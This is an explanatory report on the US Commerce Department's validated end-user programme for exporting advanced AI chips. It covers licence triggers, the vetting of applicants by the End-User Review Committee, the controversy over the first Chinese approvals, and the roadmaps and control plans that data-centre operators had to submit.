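# Validated end-user programmes for exporting advanced chips: vetting, on-site reviews, control plans and reporting duties

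## What an export licence does and what a validated end-user is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled product to a named recipient in another country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for commercial goods and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR; title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, parts 730 to 774). Most products need no licence, but the chips used to train and run AI models often do. BIS's stated reason, in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), is that foreign adversaries seek these chips for AI models that would further their military capabilities.

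A validated end-user (VEU) is a foreign company that the US government has vetted and cleared in advance to receive certain controlled items without a separate licence for each sale. BIS opened the programme in 2007 for facilities in China and India. It added a branch for data centres in other countries in October 2024 and removed that branch in November 2026.

### When a chip needs a licence

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends first on the product, and then on its destination, its recipient and its use.

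BIS lists controlled products in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The two most important codes for AI are ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds them data, and ECCN 4A090, which covers computers and servers that contain such chips. Products that contain a covered chip but belong under another heading, for instance because of their encryption functions, carry a code ending in ".z", such as 5A992.z. Together, these products are usually called "advanced computing items".

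BIS separates AI chips from ordinary processors mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform in a second. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies, and the factor of 2 reflects the two operations in each step. Nvidia's H100, a chip for data centres, performs about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,840. That is more than three times 4,800, the main threshold that BIS set for 3A090 in October 2023. The thresholds are lower for chips that pack their computing power into a small area.

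Published conversions agree with this figure. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 per chip. The White House estimate in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* equates 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 per chip. Because TPP can be summed across chips, BIS can set a limit for a whole data centre or a year's purchases without naming a chip model.

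The destination is the simplest trigger for a licence requirement. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to send advanced computing items to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

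An exporter may need a licence for any destination country, depending on who will receive the chips or how they will be used. Supplying a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country requires a licence wherever the company operates. Since November 2026, the uses that require a licence have included running data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to such companies.

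A German carmaker can normally receive a rack of H100 servers without a licence, because Germany is in none of the listed groups. The exporter needs a licence if the buyer is the German subsidiary of a Chinese company, and normally also if the buyer is a German data centre that rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

### What the exporter applies for

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS on a standard form. The applicant must name the purchaser, any intermediary, the ultimate consignee (the party that will receive the item) and the end user, if that is someone else. The applicant must also give the ECCN, quantity, unit price and total price, and describe the intended use in detail. BIS does not accept "research" or "manufacturing" as a description of the use.

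Under its regulations, BIS reviews some kinds of licence application with a presumption of denial and others case by case. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Under either policy, officials decide on a transaction with specified goods, quantity, recipient and purpose. If the customer later wants more than the licence covers, the exporter applies again.

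The controls still apply after the goods arrive. Sending a chip on to another foreign country is a reexport, and passing it to a different end user or end use within the same country is an in-country transfer. A Malaysian data centre makes a reexport if it sells its servers to a company in Thailand, and an in-country transfer if it sells them to another company in Malaysia. Either may need its own licence. The application form has a separate box for reexports, and applicants seeking a reexport licence must also identify the original consignee.

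For many years these controls did not cover remote access to computing power. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud services was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100 chips could therefore rent time on them in a third country without any export taking place. For the data-centre branch of the VEU programme, this meant that checking the location of the chips was not enough, because an operator could keep every chip in its own building and still provide the computing power to someone whom BIS would have refused.

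### Approving the buyer in advance

Under the VEU programme, the government's main decision is about the buyer. A prospective end-user applies, or an exporter or reexporter applies on its behalf. The application lists, by ECCN, the items the end-user wants to receive. The End-User Review Committee, which has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, decides whether to approve the application. BIS adds approved companies to a public list, Supplement No. 7 to part 748 of the EAR, along with their approved sites and eligible items.

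An exporter with an order from a listed company then has to check that the name, the site and the item all match the list. BIS may authorise an item for some of a company's facilities and not for others, according to its *Validated End-User Program FAQs*. Approval is also specific to a country, so a company approved for its Indian plant has no special status in China. If everything matches, the exporter obtains a certificate from the buyer on end use and compliance, then ships without a licence.

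An unsuccessful request for validated end-user status creates no new licence requirement and leaves the company eligible for ordinary licences, according to BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (15 CFR 748.15, as of November 2024).

The approval covered only certain goods, uses and destinations. BIS excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons from both branches. It also barred the activities in part 744 of the EAR, which contains the prohibitions on particular users and uses. Goods under the original branch, which BIS renamed General VEU in 2024, could go only to China and India. Buyers in China could use them only for civil purposes. The 2024 text allowed civil and military uses in India, whereas the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) had limited the whole programme to civil uses.

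The Data Center VEU covered a wider range of goods than the General VEU and applied in different countries. It covered any item on the Commerce Control List that was necessary for a data centre and needed a licence for the destination, except "600 series" military items. It could apply in any country where advanced computing items needed a licence, except the D:5 countries, which include China. A data centre in China therefore could not become a Data Center VEU, although a factory there could seek General VEU status.

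Both branches required separate authorisation before a validated end-user could reexport an item, but they also differed on in-country transfers. The General VEU branch allowed transfers to an approved end-user. The data-centre branch allowed them only between approved sites of the same company, presumably because a server moved to a different operator may serve quite different customers.

BIS sometimes called the Data Center VEU a "license exception", which is a little misleading. An exporter can generally use a licence exception when the transaction meets published conditions. One exception, created in January 2025 and since removed, let any eligible consignee receive chips with up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year. VEU status instead required a government decision about a specific company, and it permitted only what that company's entry on the list covered.

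### What each side gains, and where the risk goes

The main benefit for the buyer is certainty of supply. In the programme's early years, BIS promised faster shipments and no more doubt about whether a licence application would succeed, in *Validated End-User Program*, a page for prospective participants. A company building a chip factory or a data centre has to order equipment from many suppliers in a fixed sequence, and one pending licence can hold up the rest. The exporter also benefits because it can ship as soon as an order arrives, without applying for a licence each time.

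The programme saves the government some work and also gives it security commitments from operators. When BIS announced the data-centre branch in *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it said operators would meet strict security requirements up front and exporters would then ship under a general authorisation "instead of under multiple individual export licenses". The operators' undertakings covered a whole site, where a licence would cover a consignment, and included physical and cyber security, access for US inspectors, and regular reports on equipment and customers.

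Under a licence, officials see the quantity, the price and the stated use before the goods leave, and they can refuse the sale. Under the validated end-user (VEU) programme, no official examines the individual order. If officials wrongly approve a validated end-user, every consignment to it is at risk until someone discovers the mistake, whereas a wrongly granted licence puts only one consignment at risk.

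The main worry in both systems is diversion, the movement of an item to a person, place or use that the government has not authorised. A licence does not stop a dishonest buyer from reselling the goods a month later, but each new order requires a new application. Officials can then ask what became of the last delivery, whether the buyer has a new owner, or whether its customers have changed. A validated end-user does not need a new application for each order, so officials address the same questions through reports, inspections and the duty to tell BIS when facts in the original application change.

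The substitutes work more slowly. A Data Center VEU had to report its inventory twice a year, by 15 July for the first half of the year and by 15 January for the second. A server that arrived on 2 January might not appear in the operator's report until more than six months later. If the server had been moved elsewhere in February, BIS could in principle have learned of it earlier through an inspection or a tip, but not through the scheduled reports alone.

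### From 2007 to November 2026

The programme is much older than the controls on AI chips, and its data-centre branch had a short life.

- 19 June 2007: BIS creates the VEU authorisation by final rule. The date appears in a much later document, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, by which the agency took several chipmakers' Chinese plants off the list in 2025.
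- October 2022 and October 2023: BIS imposes controls on advanced chips, then extends them to more countries and revises them, in part through BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Data centres well outside China now need licensed supplies.
- 2 October 2024: the Data Center VEU takes effect, two days after BIS announced it.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. As Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes, the rule also split the Data Center VEU into a Universal and a National form. Companies had until 15 May to comply.
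- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the rule, and BIS tells its enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. The older chip controls stay in force, including those on China and most of the Middle East.
- 19 November 2026: a new interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and takes the data-centre branch out of the EAR.

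For the eighteen months between the last two dates, the published regulations did not match the government's practice. Baker McKenzie, writing after a chip rule of January 2026, noted that the Diffusion Rule's provisions were still in the EAR even though BIS had disowned them. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period which parts of the rule remained valid, since some only codified earlier BIS guidance. In the spring of 2026, 15 CFR 748.15 still contained a detailed data-centre programme, in a version that BIS had said it would not enforce.

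### What 15 CFR 748.15 still contains

The November 2026 rule amends part 748. Holland & Knight lists the Data Center VEU among the authorisations that the rule removes, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also treats it as rescinded. The Data Center VEU predated the AI Diffusion Rule by three months, so its October 2024 wording might have come back if BIS had undone only the Diffusion Rule's changes.

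Holland & Knight's list of the rule's significant changes includes none to the General VEU, so the present section very probably keeps the original programme: approval for named end-users in China and India, the public list in Supplement No. 7, the exclusion of missile-technology and crime-control items, and the limits on use and onward transfer. The accompanying duties on certificates, records, shipment notices and reviews should also remain. This is an inference from summaries of the rule; the exact wording is in the official text as amended on 19 November 2026.

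Older copies of the regulation are easy to mistake for the current one. A version on BIS's own website was labelled "current regulation" above a last-updated date of 1 November 2024, and it sets out both branches in full. The credit line at the foot of the section is a more reliable guide, because it lists each amendment by its volume and page in the Federal Register (FR). A copy is out of date if the last entry is 89 FR 80083 (the data-centre branch as BIS first wrote it) or 90 FR 4562 (the version from the AI Diffusion Rule).

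## What an applicant must show and how the committee decides

Applicants for validated end-user status apply in writing to BIS's Office of Exporter Services in Washington. Under BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024), the application is a request for an advisory opinion, which is ordinarily BIS's written answer to a question about how its rules apply. The applicant must send a list of the requested items and the information required by Supplement No. 8 to part 748 of the EAR.

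### What every applicant submits

Most of the required information concerns who the candidate is and what it will do with the goods. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, the applicant must give every name the candidate does business under and the street address of each of its sites in the country. It must also describe the candidate's business, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate relationship with government or military organisations.

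The applicant must list the goods, classify each item down to the subparagraph (3A090.a, for instance, rather than just 3A090), and give its performance specifications and intended use. If the candidate will use the goods at another address or plans to reexport them, the applicant must say where. Officials can then check whether the goods fit the candidate's business. A maker of aircraft panels that asked for chip-testing equipment, for example, would have to explain why it needed the equipment.

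The applicant also describes how the candidate will keep records. The application includes a statement on the candidate's letterhead, signed by someone who can legally bind the candidate. In it, the candidate acknowledges that diversion is illegal, promises to respect the limits on use and keep the required records, and agrees to on-site reviews by US officials.

The US exporter holds an ordinary licence and must pass its conditions on to the buyer, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, explained in *Export Controls* (2008). A validated end-user instead holds the authorisation itself and answers to BIS directly.

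### What data centres had to add

Officials can infer a good deal about a chip factory from its equipment, since an etching machine does one kind of work. But any customer who can log in can use a rack of AI servers, so BIS required data-centre applicants to supply more information, mostly about customers and access.

The customer list was probably the most useful part of the application. In the Federal Register notice of October 2024, BIS required every data-centre applicant to list its current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it. After the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre branch into Universal and National VEU status in January 2025, only applicants for National status, which was tied to a specific country, had to supply the list. Even a complete list depended on the operator's own know-your-customer checks. A customer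 might be a reseller or a newly formed company with an undisclosed owner, and a data centre still under construction might have few customers to name.

Applicants also had to describe their dealings with organisations on the Entity List and the Military End-User List, two BIS lists of foreign parties that exporters may not freely supply. In October 2024 BIS also named several Treasury and State Department sanctions lists. The January 2025 version of Supplement No. 8 covers only the two BIS lists and any ties to government or military organisations in Macau and the D:5 countries.

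For each building, the applicant had to describe physical security and logical security (the controls on who can log in to the machines). It also had to explain which employees had access, how the network was built and which companies provided services to it. It had to justify its need for each type of controlled item and outline its export-control training. The application also included an information security plan, which contained the technology control plan.

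BIS was also concerned about the equipment around the chips. In October 2024 it asked for a supply-chain plan that would keep prohibited technology and vendors out of the data centre. In January 2025 it narrowed this requirement to a plan for limiting certain equipment of Chinese origin.

The January 2025 version also required National VEU applicants to explain how they could verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested ping times, which measure how long a signal takes to reach a nearby secure server and return. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within two milliseconds can be at most about 200 kilometres away. Ping times are an inexpensive way to detect a smuggled server, but they do not show who is using a server that remains in the approved country.

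BIS expected about ten applications as a result of the October 2024 rule, which suggests that it was planning for a small group of large operators. For its Paperwork Reduction Act estimate, it used an existing figure of 29.4 minutes per submission, but an applicant could hardly describe its network, customers and security arrangements in that time.

### How officials weigh the application

The Commerce Department examines an application before the other agencies see it. GAO described this internal review in 2008 as having four parts:

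- Compliance staff check that the application meets the regulations, confirm who owns the company, and assess its licensing history and its plans for complying.
- Enforcement staff compare the application with the department's own files and look for adverse information.
- Technical staff consider whether the goods suit the stated use and the company's business.
- Intelligence agencies vet the parties named in the application.

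The application then goes to the End-User Review Committee (ERC). In October 2024 BIS gave the committee one list of factors for both branches of the programme, in 15 CFR 748.15(a)(3), and allowed it to consider other factors.

One factor was the company's record of "exclusive engagement in appropriate end-use activities". In 2008 GAO described this as exclusive engagement in civil activities. "Appropriate" is broader, which suits the 2024 programme because only buyers in China still had to keep to civil uses. Read literally, "exclusive" rules out a chipmaker in China that sells almost everything to phone manufacturers and a little to the army. The standard is harder to apply to a data centre, because the operator may only rent out machines, and whether the use is appropriate depends on its customers.

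The committee also considered the company's record of complying with US export controls and, separately, its ability to comply with the programme's own rules, which a company with no record could still show. A Commerce official told GAO that applicants had to show that they had, or would have, the controls and data systems needed to comply, such as a system for tracking customer orders that would let visiting officials verify a customer list. Commerce let each applicant decide how to show this. It did not require a formal internal control programme, although it did require one for the Special Comprehensive License, an older authorisation that covered many shipments from a single exporter.

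For data centres, capability included being able to guard against the misuse and diversion of computing resources. An operator with perfect records of its servers could still fail on this point if it could not tell which tenants were using them or for what.

BIS listed the company's relationships with US and foreign companies as a factor but did not explain which ones should count in its favour, so the committee has to decide. An American parent company might reassure the committee, because US authorities can easily take enforcement action against it. A foreign parent with military customers might worry the committee. The dispute over the first approvals in China was largely about this factor.

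Two of the factors were the state of the host country's export controls and its support for multilateral regimes, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate controls on dual-use goods. If a country does little to check outgoing shipments, a dishonest company there can more easily re-export chips.

For data centres, BIS also considered whether the host government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. The company could not give these assurances itself. Its national government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments, so a well-run data centre could fail to qualify because its government was unwilling or slow. There was a practical reason to involve the government, since in October 2007 China's commerce ministry had forbidden companies to host foreign officials for export-control inquiries without its permission, which made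 a company's own promise of access much less reliable.

The remaining factors were the technology roadmap, the technology control plan, the company's agreement to on-site reviews, and whether officials needed to visit before approval.

BIS described the criteria for data centres as "detailed and verifiable", and officials can check much of the information, such as an address, an owner or a server count. The decision is harder to verify because BIS set no scores, weights or minimum standards for any of the factors. Two committees could read the same file and reach different conclusions without misapplying the rule.

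### Votes, deadlines and refusals

The committee's procedures date from June 2007, and BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* still had the same wording in August 2026. The Commerce Department chairs the committee, and other agencies can join the four permanent members where appropriate. The committee must vote unanimously to approve a company or add items to an existing approval, but needs only a majority to remove a company or an item.

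The same committee decides on the Entity List, but with the voting rule reversed. A majority can add an organisation and only a unanimous vote can remove one, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024). Both rules make it easier to tighten controls on a company than to loosen them.

One agency can therefore block an approval, at least at first. An agency that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy under the procedure for disputed licence applications. According to GAO's account of that procedure, the committee decides by majority vote, and an agency that still objects can go to the Export Administration Review Board, a Cabinet-level body that also votes by majority, and then to the President. If VEU cases follow the same steps, three agencies that favour a candidate could overrule the fourth, which would weaken the unanimity requirement.

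The committee has 30 calendar days to decide after all its agencies receive the complete application. The count pauses while the committee waits for more information from the applicant. Commerce's internal review comes before the 30 days begin, so an applicant can expect to wait longer than 30 days. BIS announced the first five approvals in October 2007, about four months after it created the programme.

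The US government may also nominate a company that has not applied. Officials then notify the company, and any exporters they can identify, before the committee decides. The company may decline.

If the committee approves an application, BIS sends a letter that names the permitted items and any conditions. BIS said conditions for data centres could include a ban on access by people working for organisations or countries of concern, and a commitment not to supply such customers with computing power above the prohibited thresholds. GAO found similar letters in the original programme, some of which required customer screening or limited the kinds of chip a factory could make with the equipment. Commerce treated these letters as confidential, so outsiders can see from the public list which goods may go to which site, but not all the terms of a company's approval.

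If the committee refuses, the Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration tells the company and whoever applied on its behalf. The company remains eligible for individual licences. Supplement No. 9 lets dissatisfied agencies appeal but provides no appeal for the applicant. A refusal may still affect later licence applications, because the agencies on the committee generally also review those, and their officials will remember what they learned.

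BIS publishes approvals in the Federal Register, but Supplement No. 9 has no equivalent provision for refusals. Outsiders therefore see only the companies that passed, which makes it hard to judge how selective the committee is.

### What a clean record is worth

The compliance record seems to have mattered a great deal in the early approvals. Officials approved the first five companies in China without first visiting them because, Commerce told GAO, committee members already knew them from their long licensing history.

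A long record of receiving licensed goods is good evidence of some things. Over ten years, a company has had to describe its uses, accept conditions and deal with officials who could refuse its next order. It has probably learned to classify goods and keep files. If officials have visited and found the equipment where it should be, that is evidence of both competence and honesty.

The difficulty is that a record contains only the violations that someone found. A company that diverted goods without being caught has the same clean file as a company that never diverted any. How far a clean file should reassure the committee depends on how hard officials have looked. Let q be the share of applicants that divert goods, d the chance that a single check exposes such a company, and n the number of checks it has undergone. If honest companies always have clean records, and each check is independent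 of the others, the probability that a company with a clean record is a diverter is:

q(1 − d)ⁿ / [q(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − q)]

Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in ten diverts goods and that each check exposes a diverter one time in five. If an applicant has never been checked, its clean record is not evidence of compliance, and the probability that it diverts goods stays at 10%. That probability falls to about 8% after one clean check, 3.5% after five and 1.2% after ten. Real checks are less reassuring because they are not independent. A company that has found a way to hide a diversion from one inspector will probably hide it from the next one too.

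The limited number of checks was a weakness in the early years. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, according to GAO, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for semiconductor equipment and materials bound for China. It required a check after delivery for 903 of them, or about 62%. GAO described these checks as limited but could not publish how many took place, because Commerce argued that the figure would help violators. Before 2004 the Chinese government had restricted their number and scope. The committee presumably knew the figures, but outsiders who heard that a company had a proven record could not tell how often anyone had tested it.

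The same problem is greater with a new company, which has no violations but has also never been checked. Many data-centre operators were probably in this position, because much of the world could buy advanced chips without a licence before October 2023 and few operators would have had any reason to deal with BIS. The committee had to judge them on information about their owners and plans, and on their governments' assurances.

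An applicant's compliance record also did not cover remote access. Because renting out computing power had long fallen outside the EAR, a data centre could generally have served Chinese customers for years and kept a clean record. Its customer list was therefore much better evidence of the conduct that most worried BIS.

A company also earned its record while each new order was being examined, and approval ended that examination. The committee was therefore using behaviour under close supervision to predict behaviour under looser supervision. The prospect of losing the status may have been enough to deter violations, but the earlier record could not show that.

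A record of violations can also mislead. A large company with thousands of shipments and a good compliance department will find mistakes that a careless company never notices, and may report them itself. The kind of violation and the company's response to it matter more than the number of violations on record.

GAO's audit does not show how well the records predicted conduct, because there had been almost nothing to divert. By June 2008, only one of the three companies approved for semiconductor equipment had received any under the programme.

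### The dispute over the first five companies

The first five validated end-users were Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics, BHA Aerocomposite Parts and National Semiconductor. Together they received 18% of US licensed exports to China by value in 2006.

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, published *In China We Trust?* in January 2008. The report argued that two of the five, Hua Hong NEC and BHA, did not meet the programme's criteria because of the companies that owned them.

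Hua Hong NEC made chips to other companies' designs. The Wisconsin Project traced control of the company through its parent to China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that made military electronics and consumer goods. In December 2006 the US State Department had penalised one of the group's subsidiaries under a law against arms proliferation to Iran and Syria. Another subsidiary, which the US Justice Department had called a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army", had allegedly sold Iraq more than $27 million of telecommunications equipment in breach of sanctions.

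BHA made composite parts for aircraft. It belonged jointly to the American companies Boeing and Hexcel and to AVIC I, a Chinese state-owned company that built fighters and bombers. AVIC I half-owned a trading company, CATIC, that was under US sanctions for proliferation. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $15 million to settle allegations that it had exported sensors usable in missile guidance to China without authorisation, and according to the State Department it had continued after repeated warnings. Hexcel paid $203,400 in the same year to settle 22 alleged violations. Three of these involved shipping carbon fabric to China without a licence, and BHA could now receive the same kind of fabric licence-free.

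The Wisconsin Project cited penalties against the owners and sister companies of Hua Hong NEC and BHA, and presented diversion by either company itself as a risk. Its most direct evidence about BHA was a 2005 press report that Commerce was looking into whether Boeing had broken the terms of licences for exports to BHA.

The Wisconsin Project's most telling example came from the 1990s, when a CATIC subsidiary was involved in buying American machine tools from McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing. Several of the tools ended up in a factory that made fighter planes and cruise missiles, far from the destination US officials had approved. In 2001, a court fined the subsidiary $1 million for false statements. The Wisconsin Project pointed out that officials had discovered the diversion through conditions on the export licence, and that BHA's suppliers would no longer need such licences.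 The case supports its argument that licences help to expose diversion, although the licence did not prevent it in this case.

The Wisconsin Project suggested that a company could abuse the new status by ordering more than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. This was more plausible for materials than for large machines. An inspector can check whether a machine is on the factory floor, but carbon fibre and process chemicals are used up in production, so the inspector would have to compare years of purchases with years of output. The Wisconsin Project also suspected that the companies' share of trade had influenced their selection, since the programme would reduce paperwork most if the largest customers joined. In its executive summary, it called for Commerce to suspend the programme until GAO had investigated and officials had a review process that took account of affiliated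 companies.

The Export Law Blog reported that Representative Edward Markey sent Commerce a letter of inquiry. Commerce first answered that it approved only companies with "a demonstrable record of using sensitive technologies responsibly", according to Newser's *Tech Sales to China Raise Red Flags*, a summary of a New York Times report.

Commerce addressed ownership in its September 2008 written comments on GAO's audit. It disputed the phrase "Chinese companies", saying that none of the five was Chinese. It described two as subsidiaries of US companies, two as joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one as a public company traded in New York and Hong Kong. By elimination, the joint ventures must have been Hua Hong NEC and BHA. "Partial" was accurate, but it did not answer the objection, which concerned who the Chinese owners were and their control of Hua Hong NEC.

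Commerce also asked GAO to stop calling the companies "trusted", because the programme relied on rigorous screening. It proposed "pre-screened" or "authorized" instead. GAO replied that Commerce officials had used "trusted" themselves, including in testimony to Congress that April.

The fullest defence came in December, after The Washington Times (2008) again reported the criticism from the Wisconsin Project's director, Gary Milhollin. In BIS's *Statement of Under Secretary of Commerce Mario Mancuso* (2008), Mancuso said that the five companies had an established licensing history and a proven record of commercial use, and had undergone a "much more rigorous and demanding interagency review" than an individual licence required. He did not mention their owners. His claim about the review is plausible, given the four-part examination and the unanimous vote. However, the committee did that review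 only once, and approvals at that time had no expiry date, whereas a licence generally lasted two years.

GAO recommended suspending the programme in China because Commerce had no specific agreement with the Chinese government for on-site reviews and no settled procedures for carrying them out. It did not take up the Wisconsin Project's case. It had begun its audit in October 2007, before the group's report appeared, and it accepted that the approved companies had a long history of using exports responsibly.

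Both sides could be right about the facts, since Hua Hong NEC may have had an excellent record while its parent group supplied the Chinese military. They disagreed about whether to judge the factory or the group that controlled it. Commerce had confirmed the companies' ownership in its own review, so it probably knew most of what the Wisconsin Project published and gave it less weight. The text of 748.15(a)(3) supports either approach. By 2024 BIS required data-centre applicants to disclose their dealings with listed organisations, but it still had no rule on how much military business elsewhere in a corporate group should disqualify a candidate.

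## The technology roadmap and the technology control plan

The committee's list of factors includes two documents that applicants write about themselves. A technology roadmap describes the technology an applicant uses now and plans to use. A technology control plan sets out the applicant's measures for keeping controlled items and computing power from unauthorised people and uses. BIS lists the two as separate factors for both branches of the programme in 15 CFR 748.15(a)(3) but defines neither, so these meanings come from ordinary usage.

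In Supplement No. 8, BIS explicitly asked data-centre applicants for a technology control plan, though in only one line, and did not explicitly ask any applicant for a technology roadmap. Officials who wanted a roadmap had to piece one together from the applicant's other answers, such as the items requested, their intended uses and the potential customers, or use BIS's general power to ask for more information.

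### What the committee can learn from a roadmap

Chipmakers are used to writing roadmaps because they plan their factories around successive generations of manufacturing process. For many years the industry also published a shared forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). BIS has used that forecast to limit an approval. Its public list, reprinted in the Federal Register (2024), allows the Chinese sites of the chip designer Advanced Micro Devices to receive certain technology only for use "during the ITRS process".

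Officials can use a factory's roadmap to match each requested machine to a step in present or planned production. A factory that plans to move to the next generation of chips in two years has an obvious reason to request the etching equipment that generation needs. A request for equipment two generations ahead, or for five machines when planned output needs two, is harder to justify.

The committee can then approve less than the applicant wanted. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment, a Chinese company that builds chipmaking machines, may receive only components and accessories under two equipment headings on the list. That limit suits a company that needs parts for its own machines, although the public list gives no reasons.

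For a data centre, the roadmap mostly covers quantity and timing, because the same chips can do almost any AI work. A useful roadmap would give the number and model of chips and the power supply at opening and at each later stage. Officials can check some of this against physical facts. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them could draw 14 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. An operator that asked for 20,000 H100s but had only a 10-megawatt grid connection would have to explain where it would run them.

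The roadmap also gives officials a baseline for judging later growth. Suppose an operator plans to have 4,000 chips at opening, 7,000 after a year and 10,000 after two years. If it reports 7,200 after the first year, officials have little to ask about. If it reports 9,500, the gap gives them a reason to ask that they would not have without the forecast. The operator may have found customers sooner than it expected, but it should be able to name them.

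Officials should compare total processing performance (TPP) as well as the number of chips. If the operator replaces 7,000 chips with 7,000 newer ones that each have twice the TPP, its computing power doubles. It also has 7,000 used chips to dispose of, each probably still far above the control threshold. If its roadmap covers replacement, the operator should therefore specify where the old chips will go.

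The applicant sets this baseline and has a reason to set it high. An operator that needs 10,000 chips but forecasts 20,000 can order the surplus without departing from its roadmap. In October 2024 BIS set no general ceiling on the number of chips at a site, and its public list gives eligible items by ECCN (the control-list code) without quantities. Any ceiling for a particular site had to come from the conditions in the confidential approval letter. Honest operators also forecast badly because the AI market changes quickly, so growth beyond the roadmap is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of diversion.

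### What goes into a control plan

Companies that handle controlled technology commonly write control plans to say who may enter which rooms, open which files and work on which projects. In Supplement No. 8, BIS used the term more narrowly, for a description of "how much compute [computing power] is required for the various end uses involved".

This budget was one of six parts of the applicant's information security plan, and the other five covered most of what a control plan usually contains. BIS asked only for an overview of the security plan, which an applicant could presumably write without submitting its detailed procedures.

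The budget lists the compute planned for each end use. Officials can check whether these uses account for the number of chips requested, and later compare the figures with actual use.

The cybersecurity part of the plan covers how the operator keeps intruders out. In its explanation of the October 2024 rule, BIS said the plan should include compliance with "relevant NIST standards" (those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). It did not say which standards were relevant, and the phrase does not appear in Supplement No. 8 itself. Good cybersecurity stops outsiders from stealing computing time or a customer's AI model, but it does little to stop a front company with a valid contract and password, which was closer to what BIS feared.

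The most useful logs for export control show how many chips each customer account used and for how many hours. Officials would want to know how long the operator keeps these logs, whether its administrators can alter them, and whether anyone reads them. Supplement No. 8 set no minimum requirements for any of this.

Only cloud providers had to supply the part on tenant identity and access management. It covered the standard settings for each new customer, or tenant, and the process for checking a tenant's identity and issuing and withdrawing its credentials. An official might look for ways to get in without a check, such as opening an account with only a credit card. They might also look at whether tenants can create accounts for their own clients, whom the operator may know nothing about.

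**Personnel security.** Administrators usually have wider access than any customer. An administrator who can create accounts and assign machines could give a prohibited user computing power without any contract. Background checks reduce this risk, as does barring the employee who approves a customer from allocating chips to that customer.

The operator had to explain how it would identify, investigate and report incidents. If the plan counts only break-ins as incidents, staff who discover that a customer has a hidden Chinese owner may treat it as a commercial matter and not report it.

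BIS dealt with Chinese equipment separately, in the supply-chain plan. In the October 2024 text of Supplement No. 8, it asked for a plan to exclude all Chinese-origin equipment and all Chinese vendors. Read literally, that would have covered cables, fans and power supplies, many of which come from China.

In January 2025, BIS adopted narrower wording that covered AI chips, servers and advanced networking gear made by companies based in Macau or a D:5 country (one under a US arms embargo), and equipment that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk. The new wording addressed the more serious danger, that a supplier could use networking gear to monitor traffic or access the machines. Operators that relied on AI chips from a Chinese company such as Huawei would also have had to stop using them.

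### Universal and National VEUs under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS wrote its most detailed security requirements in January 2025, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, so VEU status would have mattered to many more companies. It also introduced controls on the most advanced closed AI models, according to a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025).

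BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how many data centre operators could have met its requirements. Companies would have had 365 days from publication to comply with the three paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel, according to BIS. The requirements are still good evidence of what officials wanted from data centres.

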